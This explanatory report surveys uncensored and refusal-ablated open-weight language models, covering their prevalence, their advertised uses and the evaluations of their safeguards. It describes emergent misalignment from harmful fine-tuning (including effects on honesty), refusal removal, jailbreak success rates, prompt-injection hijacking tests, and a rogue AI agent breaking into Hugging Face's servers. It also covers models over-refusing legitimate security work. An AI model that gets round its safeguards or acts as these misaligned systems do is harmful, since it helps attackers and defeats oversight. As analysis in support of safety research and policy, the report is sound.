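Researchers have shown many times that fine-tuning can make a model broadly malicious. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The examples covered only programming, but according to the summary in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, proposed violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. This spread of harmful behavior from a narrow task to unrelated conversations is called emergent misalignment.

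*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that, in control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Flawed code alone was evidently not enough. It seems to have mattered that the original examples showed an assistant giving people bad code without a good reason.

OpenAI ran the experiment that bears most directly on uncensored models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which they made by filtering refusals out of its training examples and then rewarding it for answering every query. It scored 7% for misalignment on 44 questions designed to bring out malicious or unethical answers. The bad answers fell in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model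 showed no general malice. When the researchers trained it on bad advice about subjects such as health, law or car maintenance, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training.

A model can therefore lack refusals without being generally malicious. The evidence is indirect for ablated models, because OpenAI never trained this model to refuse, whereas ablation removes refusals a model has already learned. The 7% also includes some very serious failures. But if lacking refusals were enough to cause emergent misalignment, the helpful-only model should have shown it before its training on bad advice.

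Research on the internal mechanism supports the same conclusion. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal state that represent a kind of character. When the researchers blocked these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Broad misalignment thus depends on these specific directions, although the experiment doesn't show how much they overlap with the model's internal representation of refusal.

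Emergent misalignment also affects honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. A before-and-after comparison of this kind is missing for ablation.

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours in them, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment score often behaved badly in quite different ways. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. The researchers recorded refusals separately, because a model can refuse less without becoming deceptive or hostile.

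The method of removal therefore matters. Someone who fine-tunes a model to comply has to choose example answers, and Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which training on harmful content produced emergent misalignment. A model trained on careless or malicious answers could act against its own user, while one trained on accurate answers to the same forbidden questions might not. Users can't tell from the word "uncensored" on a download page which kind of examples the maker used.

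When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers, the helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. An uncensored model may therefore be a riskier starting point for further training with a badly designed reward. The damage was reversible in the case they examined, where 200 examples of good behaviour fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

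### Misuse and misalignment

Removal affects the risks of misuse and misalignment very differently. Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm, while misalignment here means that a model with stray aims does harm nobody asked for.

Removing refusals raises the risk of misuse, because the model becomes willing to help with more harmful requests. How useful that help is depends on the model's skill. In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) tested small models on legitimate security work and on ten requests for misuse. Removing the refusal direction raised the average security score only from 0.46 to 0.50, while the share of misuse requests that the models carried out rose from 0.10 to 0.47. Training these small models on authorised security tasks worked far better, raising the security score to 0.87 with the share of misuse requests carried out at 0.13.

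Larger models can do more once their refusals are removed. *Willing but Unable* (2026) tests programming models that initially refused to insert security flaws into safe code. On one set of tasks, the 14-billion-parameter model refused every time before ablation, so it produced no usable code. Afterwards, 95% of its answers were valid code. This shows that the model complied and had basic competence, but not that each answer contained a working flaw. Young's summary of the study notes that the models' size limited how often they succeeded.

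Other ways of tampering with a model have the same limit. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models and found at least one attack on each that made it much more harmful while lowering its score on a knowledge test by no more than 10%. When they dropped that condition, some attacks produced models that complied readily but may have been too damaged to give practical help. Removal only unlocks what a model can already do, so the danger will grow as the original models become more capable, even if removal methods never improve.

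There is much less evidence on misalignment. Ablation has side effects, including more optimistic predictions and lower scores for truthfulness, but no experiment has shown that it gives a model aims of its own. The helpful-only GPT-4o is a reason to doubt that ablation usually does this. The danger of misalignment from fine-tuning on harmful examples is better documented, and it can also arise in models that nobody set out to uncensor.

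Even so, losing refusals could make an existing misalignment more harmful. For example, a company might let an uncensored model operate its computers, and another program with a misaligned goal might send it a request to help disable a security system. The original model might have refused, but the uncensored one would probably comply, even if nothing in its own training inclined it to disable the system.

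## How widely are uncensored models used, and for what?

Nobody knows how many people use uncensored models, because most of the models run on private computers. Researchers instead count mainly uploaded model files, their downloads, and the applications that mention them. Uncensored models make up about one in 200 model repositories on Hugging Face and probably no more than 6% of language-model downloads. The specific uses their makers advertise most often are sexual role-play and fiction. There is much less evidence of use by criminals and extremists, and it comes mostly from advertisements and forum posts.

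### How many models there are

A repository on Hugging Face is a page that holds the files of one model, or occasionally several. Sokhansanj's keyword search, described earlier, covered only models that write text. By 9 September 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, which was at most 0.43% of the more than 2 million repositories on the site at the time.

A later count by 10a Labs covered January 2024 to early March 2026. Its researchers searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and checked everything published by 15 prolific makers. GPT-5 then screened the 17,727 candidates and rejected about 30% as false hits, leaving 12,360. Of these, 178 were datasets and 12,182 were model repositories. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, found 2,669,509 public model repositories on the site on 28 February 2026, so the uncensored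 share was about 0.46%.

The methods behind the two shares differ too much for the small rise between them to be meaningful. Both totals include models for images, speech and other purposes, so the share among language models alone must be higher.

Most of the repositories are compressed copies. After someone uploads an uncensored model, other people compress it by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on a home computer. 10a Labs found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 per original, and the rest were merged models. The originals came from at least 1,055 accounts, 61% of which had published only one.

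Lin and colleagues used a less direct method, because many descriptions on Hugging Face don't indicate whether a model has safeguards. They collected 17,104 candidates and drew a graph linking each to the models and datasets it came from. A model fine-tuned from an uncensored one on a dataset of harmful answers is probably uncensored too, even if its description omits this. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,218 models labeled "uncensored" and 1,218 with documented safety training, then used it to classify the rest. It identified 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025.

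To check the result, they put 55 harmful questions to 84 of the models classed as uncensored and 22 classed as censored. The uncensored group answered 69% without a recognisable refusal phrase, compared with 23% for the censored group. The network was therefore detecting a real difference, though some models it classed as uncensored still refused often.

Of the 11,598 models, 8,647 were compressed copies, which leaves just under 3,000 others. This is close to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted using a quite different method over a different period. Both counts suggest that there were a few thousand distinct uncensored models and that most of the models in the larger totals were copies.

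The most recent figure is from *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. This is about half the 10a Labs total, but it doesn't show a decline, because the article counted only three tags and 10a Labs searched much more widely.

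### How fast the number is growing

The largest growth figure comes from an NPR report that WYSU published in May 2026, when Hugging Face listed over 6,000 ablated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The report also cites research by the counterterrorism centre NCITE, which found that ablated models now outnumber those uncensored by other methods.

However, part of this tenfold rise reflects a change of method. Lin and colleagues found that makers had used training or fine-tuning in 1,620 cases and ablation in only 548. Some makers who now use ablation would presumably have used fine-tuning a few years ago.

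The 10a Labs figures for original models give a better idea of the effect of easier removal. Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the automated removal tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

Total uploads, which include copies, seem to have grown less sharply than originals, which quadrupled. Total uploads peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. Lin and colleagues counted 872 new uncensored models in March 2025, up from 42 in April 2023. They used a broader definition, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that total uploads also quadrupled.

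More uploads don't necessarily mean more use, either. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main website for sharing software, for applications built around uncensored models. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, compared with 140 to 188 each month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, months before the removal tool came out, and coincided with improvements in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The documentation for 43% of the applications mentions Ollama. For people building applications, ease of installation seems to have mattered more than a wide choice of models.

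### What the download figures can show

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories of uncensored models, although 837 had no download data. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular standard model, had 38.4 million by itself.

The top five accounts served 60.6% of these downloads, and the top 20 served 85.8%. The largest account served 21.5%, and it mainly compresses other people's models. 10a Labs notes that this account takes public requests for conversions and has about 3,000 discussions on its request page. These requests are direct evidence that users want particular models in a form they can run, although about a fifth of the account's output is ordinary models.

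The uncensored share of all downloads can't be calculated exactly, because no published total for language models covers the same site and date and uses the same counting method as the uncensored figure. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) comes closest, tracking about 1,500 leading open language models. By September 2025, the Qwen models had 325.4 million downloads and Meta's Llama models had 323.7 million. Adding Sokhansanj's count of 43.1 million downloads for uncensored models gives about 692 million, of which the uncensored models account for 6.2%.

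The true share is probably below 6%, because this total leaves out every other model family and most copies of ordinary models uploaded by third parties. But 6% is only a rough ceiling, since Sokhansanj's search may have missed models whose makers used none of the keywords, and Lambert and Brand made their total smaller by removing suspicious spikes from their older data.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records and finds 2.2 billion downloads of all kinds of model between June 2020 and August 2025. Sokhansanj's figure would be 2% of that total. This share is lower but less reliable, because the internal records count at most one download per user per model per day, while Sokhansanj's figure comes from public counts, which don't have that limit.

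Nobody has published a comparable download figure for uncensored models since September 2025. Lambert and Brand found that downloads of the leading models grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, to 2.04 billion, but downloads of uncensored models may have grown at a different rate.

### Why downloads aren't users

Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A program that fetches the model each time it starts on a rented computer can therefore add hundreds of downloads for one user. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of OPT-125M, a small, old model with very few real users, which a widely used software project downloads automatically during testing.

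People can also inflate download counts deliberately. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of an OpenAI release. The copy contained malware and showed over 200,000 downloads in a day. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the count as probably artificial. Makers of uncensored models could inflate their counts in the same way, though this copy was not an uncensored model.

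Download counts can also understate use. Someone can download a model once and use it every day for years, and a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hosting sites, whose downloads Hugging Face doesn't count.

The definition of "uncensored" can make an even bigger difference. The 11,598 models in the study by Lin and colleagues averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million altogether, four times Sokhansanj's total. But the ten most downloaded include seven models from which nobody had removed any safety training: Mistral-7B-v0.1 (the base model discussed earlier, with nearly 20 million downloads), four older base models, and two official Mistral assistants. These seven account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the study's total.

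The average also hides how unpopular most of the models are. Only about 8% of them had more than 10,000 downloads.

Sokhansanj's list has its own false entries. A model tagged "roleplay" may still refuse harmful requests, and a search for "unsafe" could find a model designed to detect unsafe text. The 43.1 million is therefore a count of downloads of models whose labels suggest they are uncensored. The compliance test can't show how many of the repositories belong on the list, because Sokhansanj chose to test models that looked modified.

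### Hosted and private use

Few people seem to use uncensored models through the large commercial services. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many providers through one account. But some smaller companies specialise in uncensored models. 10a Labs describes one, Venice.ai, which sells access to several of them alongside mainstream models, and found 77 GitHub projects that use Venice.ai's service or a model Venice.ai commissioned.

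Private use is probably much larger. The most common model size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion parameters. A model that size takes up around 16 gigabytes and runs on a good gaming computer. After downloading it, the owner can run it offline, where nobody else will see the prompts. Accounts of what people do with these models therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what makers advertise and which applications developers build.

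### What the makers advertise

Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions and tags of their 11,598 models for words that indicate a purpose. The method was correct for 93 of the 100 models they checked by hand. A model can have several purposes, so the shares overlap.

| Advertised purpose | Models | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 43.6% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 29.7% |
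| Sexual content | 2,411 | 20.8% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20.4% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7.2% |
| Unrestricted programming | 807 | 7.0% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 3.6% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3.4% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2.1% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2.0% |

The study calls all ten of these "malicious functionalities", which is hard to justify. Medical advice is not malicious, and adults in many countries can lawfully write erotic or violent fiction. Security companies need to imitate attackers to test their clients' defences.

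The table shows what makers thought would interest people, and its counts are distorted because compressed copies usually repeat the original model's description. An erotic model with ten copies therefore counts eleven times. Even so, adult role-play is more than eight times as common as offensive cybersecurity, and role-play models would have to be copied far more often than cybersecurity models to account for all of that gap.

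### What developers build

An application is stronger evidence of use than a tag, because someone has built something with the model. Lin and colleagues started with 853 websites that advertised uncensored AI services and narrowed them down to 188 that offered text generation. They identified the models behind 65 of these by checking settings pages, discussion forums and network traffic, and found that 52 of the 65 used at least one uncensored open-weight model.

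Adult role-play was again the most common service, offered by 37 of the 52 sites. Fifteen offered general uncensored chat, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered adult storytelling. Some sites offered more than one. The sample is skewed towards erotic services because two of the seven directories the researchers searched list only adult chatbots.

About 71% of these websites let customers choose a closed model or one with safety training as well as an uncensored one. The site's operator might use an uncensored model for erotic scenes and a more capable ordinary model for everything else.

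One of the sites, the erotic role-play service Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users according to its own discussion server, and charged from $19.99 a month. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts whose owners mentioned paying, which they treat as a minimum count of paying users. They also cite reporting that the service offered role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. They add that the operator had begun to remove such prompts and that some users were finding ways around its rules.

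The uses found on GitHub are different, partly because programmers use the site to share tools. The 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found there include general chatbots (37%), cybersecurity tools (16%) and programs that process documents (16%). Only 92, or under 6%, were for adult role-play or storytelling.

The two studies disagree about how many GitHub applications are malicious. 10a Labs puts the share at 25%, or 411 applications, and calls the rest ambiguous. Lin and colleagues examined 229 applications and classed most as benign and 14 as malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, including one that imitates Hitler.

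The difference probably has several causes. 10a Labs searched later and much more widely, and found 257 cybersecurity tools. It also counted any application whose content deliberately exploits the lack of safeguards. It used an AI model to sort the applications, and no human checked the model's accuracy, whereas two security specialists reviewed every application in the smaller study. The 25% figure is best read as a rough estimate of the share of applications that look malicious from their descriptions.

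Most of these projects seem to have very few users. On GitHub, people can give a project a star to bookmark it or show approval. The 1,643 applications had a total of about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each. Even a tool advertised as a master hacker had only 201. Its author built it by writing instructions for an existing uncensored model, without modifying the model further.

### Role-play on ordinary models

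Role-play is also popular on open models that nobody has uncensored. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, provides the best evidence. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed, and programming for 15–20%.

The researchers couldn't read the conversations, so they relied on a Google classifier that assigned topics to about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The topic figures begin in May 2025. They measure the amount of text rather than the number of users, so a few players with very long stories have a large effect on them.

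Much of this role-play may have been innocent. Across open and closed models, the classifier labelled nearly 60% of role-play tokens as role-playing games, 15.6% as resources for writers and 15.4% as adult content. If the adult share was the same for open models alone, adult role-play made up about 8% of their traffic. The true share could be higher, because the classifier saw at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and a story that starts as a fantasy game may turn erotic later.

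OpenRouter offered almost no uncensored models at the time, so most of its role-players were evidently content with ordinary ones. Closed models, which usually have the strictest safeguards, handled about 42% of role-play tokens in late 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-players partly because they have fewer content filters. Open models are also cheap, which matters for a hobby that uses so much text, and the study can't separate the two reasons.

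Usage may be different on home computers. The study points out that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, outside OpenRouter's data, and most uncensored models are small. Someone whose requests for stories are repeatedly refused also has a reason to leave OpenRouter and download an uncensored model, so the people who most want one may be missing from the data.

### Security work and research

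Security specialists have reason to want fewer refusals, because defending a system often involves studying or imitating an attack. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's servers. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the company's security team first tried leading American models, whose safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team then used GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai, to analyse more than 17,000 log entries on its own machines.

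This case shows that refusals can get in the way of urgent, legitimate work. It doesn't show a need for uncensored models, because the open model GLM 5.2 was enough for the team, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone had removed the safety training from their copy.

Makers of uncensored models advertise to people who want to attack systems. Stokel-Walker describes a version of GLM-5.3 "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose creators say it has produced working ransomware. Those creators have an interest in making the model sound powerful, and the article gives no evidence that anyone has used it in an attack. The description could also attract professional security testers, hobbyists and curious people.

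Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice told NPR, in the report on WYSU, that models without safeguards can help catch criminals and support security research. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said the police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks, but neither he nor Schwartz gave figures. The Swiss court's test of an ablated model for translating criminal rulings is better documented, as are the many academic experiments described in earlier sections. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the total use is professional or academic.

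### Crime and extremism

Lin and colleagues made the most systematic search for criminal use, examining 16,106 listings from three underground forums. They found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted applications, and in most of the other 12, experienced users explained how to build one. The advertised uses were mainly erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking.

Some of the best-known AI products marketed to criminals may not have required anyone to remove safety training. The sellers of WormGPT, one such chatbot, said it ran on GPT-J-6B, an early base model that Lin and colleagues count as uncensored under their broad definition.

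The 32 listings show that people in these forums offer and recommend uncensored models, but not how many people bought them or whether anyone used them to commit a crime. In an experiment Sokhansanj cites, researchers showed what a criminal could do by having an uncensored model write basic ransomware and a more capable, safeguarded model improve it.

The public evidence of their use for extremism and fraud is anecdotal. The NPR report on WYSU describes a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found the post. The report doesn't say which model the person used, whether the answer was accurate or whether the claim was true.

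The fraud case is similar. Alice found an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended the automated removal tool. This is evidence that a would-be fraudster wanted an uncensored model, but NPR's account doesn't report any scam calls.

Cases like these become known because someone talked about them. If a fraudster downloaded a model and used it to write messages to victims without telling anyone, researchers would find no forum posts about it, and the victims could not tell which model wrote the messages.

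## Do companies and governments keep the safety training they inherit?

Organisations that build on an open-weight model have reasons to keep its refusals that hobbyists lack. Customers may complain or sue if a company's chatbot helps someone make a weapon, and an intruder may use an internal model to attack its owner. But refusals cost money when they interrupt legitimate work. Companies, rival developers and governments have all kept some safeguards and gone without others, and their choices depend largely on the work they want the model to do.

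### Selling a model without refusals

Abliteration AI, a Palo Alto startup founded in 2025, sells access to models whose refusals it has removed. Its latest model is a version of GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that Anthropic's team also stripped of refusals. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company promises AI that "doesn't say no" and advertises the model for offensive cybersecurity, red teaming (attacking a system to test it) and trials of AI agents. Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report from 3 September, dates the launch to that Monday, 31 August, three days after the original weights appeared on Hugging Face.

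*Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that Abliteration AI runs its modified model itself and charges for access, without letting customers download the weights. It also reports that other people have published free ablated versions of GLM-5.3. The company is therefore mostly selling convenience, since few customers want to rent and maintain a data-centre machine to run a free version.

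The company says that one of the first areas of strong demand is testing AI agents like those banks deploy. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system. A tester can try to trick the agent into making an unauthorised payment, but an ordinary model may refuse to help write the tricks. The tester uses the uncensored model to write them instead, while the bank's own agent keeps its safeguards.

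This is the seller's own account of its market, and it includes no sales figures. SC Media's *Abliteration AI launches service for uncensored AI models* quotes a co-founder, Devon, who wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what bad actors do. Critics doubt that defenders will be the only customers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote on X that he found it alarming for American companies to sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen predicted a grey market in similar services.

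Abliteration AI doesn't require standard identity checks, which it considers a poor way to tell legitimate from abusive use. A passport doesn't show what its holder plans to do, but checking it would let the company ban an abuser or help the police find one. For regular access, the company stores neither prompts nor responses, so investigators might have few records to work from after a crime.

Even this company blocks text about self-harm and sexual content involving children. It also offers business customers an optional layer for setting their own rules. *Platform overview*, the company's product page, illustrates the layer with invented requests. In these examples, the layer allows a request for reconnaissance techniques under a policy for authorised security work, refuses to help someone harass a coworker, masks a patient's details before they reach the model and softens an angry message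 to a support desk. The examples show what the company thinks businesses will pay for, but not how many customers use the layer.

Some customers can get a less restricted model directly from its developer. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, describe Anthropic's Mythos 5 as a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. Gizmodo reports that many customers complained after Fable 5's release in June that it refused harmless requests on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting have less reason to go to a company like Abliteration AI, but those that fail or don't want to apply can use a modified open-weight model.

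### Losing refusals by accident

A company can also lose refusals it meant to keep, because fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken them, as described earlier. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on claims letters could easily miss the change, because its tests will measure how well the model writes letters.

The loss isn't always large. In the experiment by David and Gervais described earlier, training small models on authorised security tasks barely raised the share of misuse requests they carried out. A bigger loss would not have been surprising, because security training is close in subject to the misuse the models were meant to refuse. But the test had only ten misuse requests, so it could have missed a moderate loss.

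A company can check for erosion by putting the same unsafe requests to the model before and after fine-tuning, but it needs many requests. With 30, a rise in the compliance rate from 10% to 20% means an increase from three harmful answers to six, which could happen by chance. Detecting such a rise with reasonable confidence takes around 200 requests for each version, if the two tests are treated as separate samples. A small firm that has just spent a week preparing its claims letters may well skip the test.

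If the firm finds a loss, it can fine-tune the model again with refusals among the examples. Developers do similar work when they update their own models. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, and according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, that training rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The model's score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, more than doubled, which Z.ai had not intended. The company told Reuters that it had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A firm that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes usually has no safety team to add such training.

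### What companies add to a model

A filter outside the model avoids this kind of erosion, because fine-tuning the model doesn't change the filter's weights. Meta's Llama Guard filters classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the open-weight classifier mentioned earlier, applies a policy written by the company using it, which suits a business whose limits differ from the developer's. A children's tutoring service might block far more than the original model refuses, and a hospital might block less.

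The developers of these products seem to expect companies to want more protection than a downloaded model provides. But the products' existence doesn't show how many companies use them, and download counts would be as poor a guide to that as they are for uncensored models.

Professional advisers assume that companies need extra controls. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* says organisations running the model must handle access controls, logging, monitoring and policy enforcement themselves. The law firm Akerman issued an alert after a *Financial Times* journalist removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. In the alert, the firm treats removable safeguards as a vulnerability and outlines governance measures for affected organisations.

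The risk to those organisations is less direct than the word "vulnerability" suggests. If a stranger ablates their own copy of Llama, the copy on a company's server doesn't change. The company has a problem if an employee swaps in a modified version or its developers unknowingly download one. Criminals could also use a modified copy to attack the company, but they can do that whether or not it uses Llama.

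For many companies, the most valuable safeguard is one that protects them from outside attackers, which has little to do with refusing their own users. A company that lets a model read its email, for example, needs the model to ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested this by planting hostile instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model, it picked the most effective of 31 published attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that these attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated search to tailor attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

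A company would want to keep this resistance to hijacking, but it may not know whether an uncensored version still has it. CAISI tested no ablated models. Removing a model's refusals might also weaken this resistance, since both involve declining to follow an instruction, or the two might be separate inside the model. Anyone planning to give an ablated model access to real accounts should first test whether it still resists hijacking.

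### Whether rival developers copy the safeguards

Developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek train their own models, so they inherit methods, not weights, from the leading laboratories. They catch up quickly in capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

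If safety practice spread at the same speed, GLM-5.2 would refuse roughly what the leading closed models had refused half a year earlier. CAISI's results, published in July 2026, are mixed. In one test, the evaluators gave the model 30 requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or evading a defence. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the evaluators used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed.

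The evaluators then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench. In each task, the model is given a version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and told to turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can. It works as an agent, writing and running code over as many as 300 messages. GLM-5.2 never refused during any of the ten tasks.

The difference probably lies in how clearly the requests reveal the harm. Someone who asks for help sabotaging a named victim has stated the harm in the prompt. But a professional tester might supply faulty software and ask for a working exploit, or for help with any step along the way. A competent attacker has no reason to state a malicious purpose, and CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when none is stated.

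This also explains how the safety non-profit SaferAI could report that the same model refused nothing. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive-cybersecurity tasks and dual-use biology tasks, which involve knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. Such tasks measure what a model can do and seldom include a stated criminal motive. SaferAI's finding is therefore consistent with CAISI's results on ten exploit-building tasks and doesn't contradict its results on 30 openly malicious requests.

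In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. The test didn't measure whether the answers were correct. CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with any filters the developer had placed around them, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without Z.ai's hosted service. This is a fair comparison of what users can obtain, but a less fair one of the two countries' safety training, because some of the American refusals may have come from the filters.

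Other models have the same problem as GLM-5.2. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98–100% of attempts.

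Rival developers may have a commercial reason to leave things this way. SaferAI, a legitimate user, couldn't finish its cybersecurity test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after having the same problem with American models during the break-in described earlier, which Baptista and Chen attribute to a rogue OpenAI agent. A developer trying to win customers from Anthropic or OpenAI can offer a model that refuses less, without having to advertise it.

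### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai took more visible precautions with its next model, GLM-5.3. It said it would use the two weeks between announcing the model and releasing the weights to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. Z.ai promised to widen access "through a consistent and responsible process", and Baptista and Chen likened this to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Mythos with chosen defenders.

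The practice of delaying the release of dangerous models seems to have spread, though with a shorter delay. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and still hadn't released it to the public five months later, while Z.ai waited two weeks. Z.ai argued that defensive tools should reach small security teams and maintainers of open-source software, not all of whom can expect a closed laboratory to give them access. Even if that is right, it's unclear what a two-week delay could achieve.

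Z.ai listed three protections: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is certain to come with the downloaded model. Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users, but the public weights still had considerable cybersecurity ability. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

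CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September. As Vonk summarises it, GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, and about four months behind the best American models. It scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best American score was 100%. The gap is much smaller in Anthropic's figures, partly because the two teams counted differently. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3, which appeared in August, with a model from April. GLM-5.3 roughly matched that model, which was April's best, so Anthropic's results also put it about four months behind, despite the different scores.

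Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They tried each technique 50 times in a simulated setting. The 100% comes from a copy whose weights they had edited, which they could do because the weights were public, so it isn't evidence that Z.ai trained the model carelessly. Most of the comparison with Claude also reflects differences in access rather than training, because outsiders can't edit Claude's weights or write the start of its reasoning.

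The lowest figure, for the cover story described earlier, is more informative because anyone can also try a cover story on Claude, which refused. With only 50 runs, the true rate for GLM-5.3 could be anywhere from about half to three quarters, but even half is a poor result for a model that had just received two weeks of extra safety work. CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2. Both models refuse most plainly malicious requests but often help when the purpose sounds legitimate or isn't stated.

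Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with the cheaper GLM-5.3, and a finding that open weights are dangerous supports its decision to keep its own weights private. Vonk points out that Anthropic's post describes the model as released "without meaningful safeguards" and doesn't mention the two-week delay. Anthropic is the only source for the exact rates, but the general finding has other support. Two government institutes and two non-profits, none of which sells a rival product, found similar weaknesses in comparable Chinese models. Vonk thinks Anthropic and Z.ai can both be right, because Z.ai did build in refusals and users could remove them.

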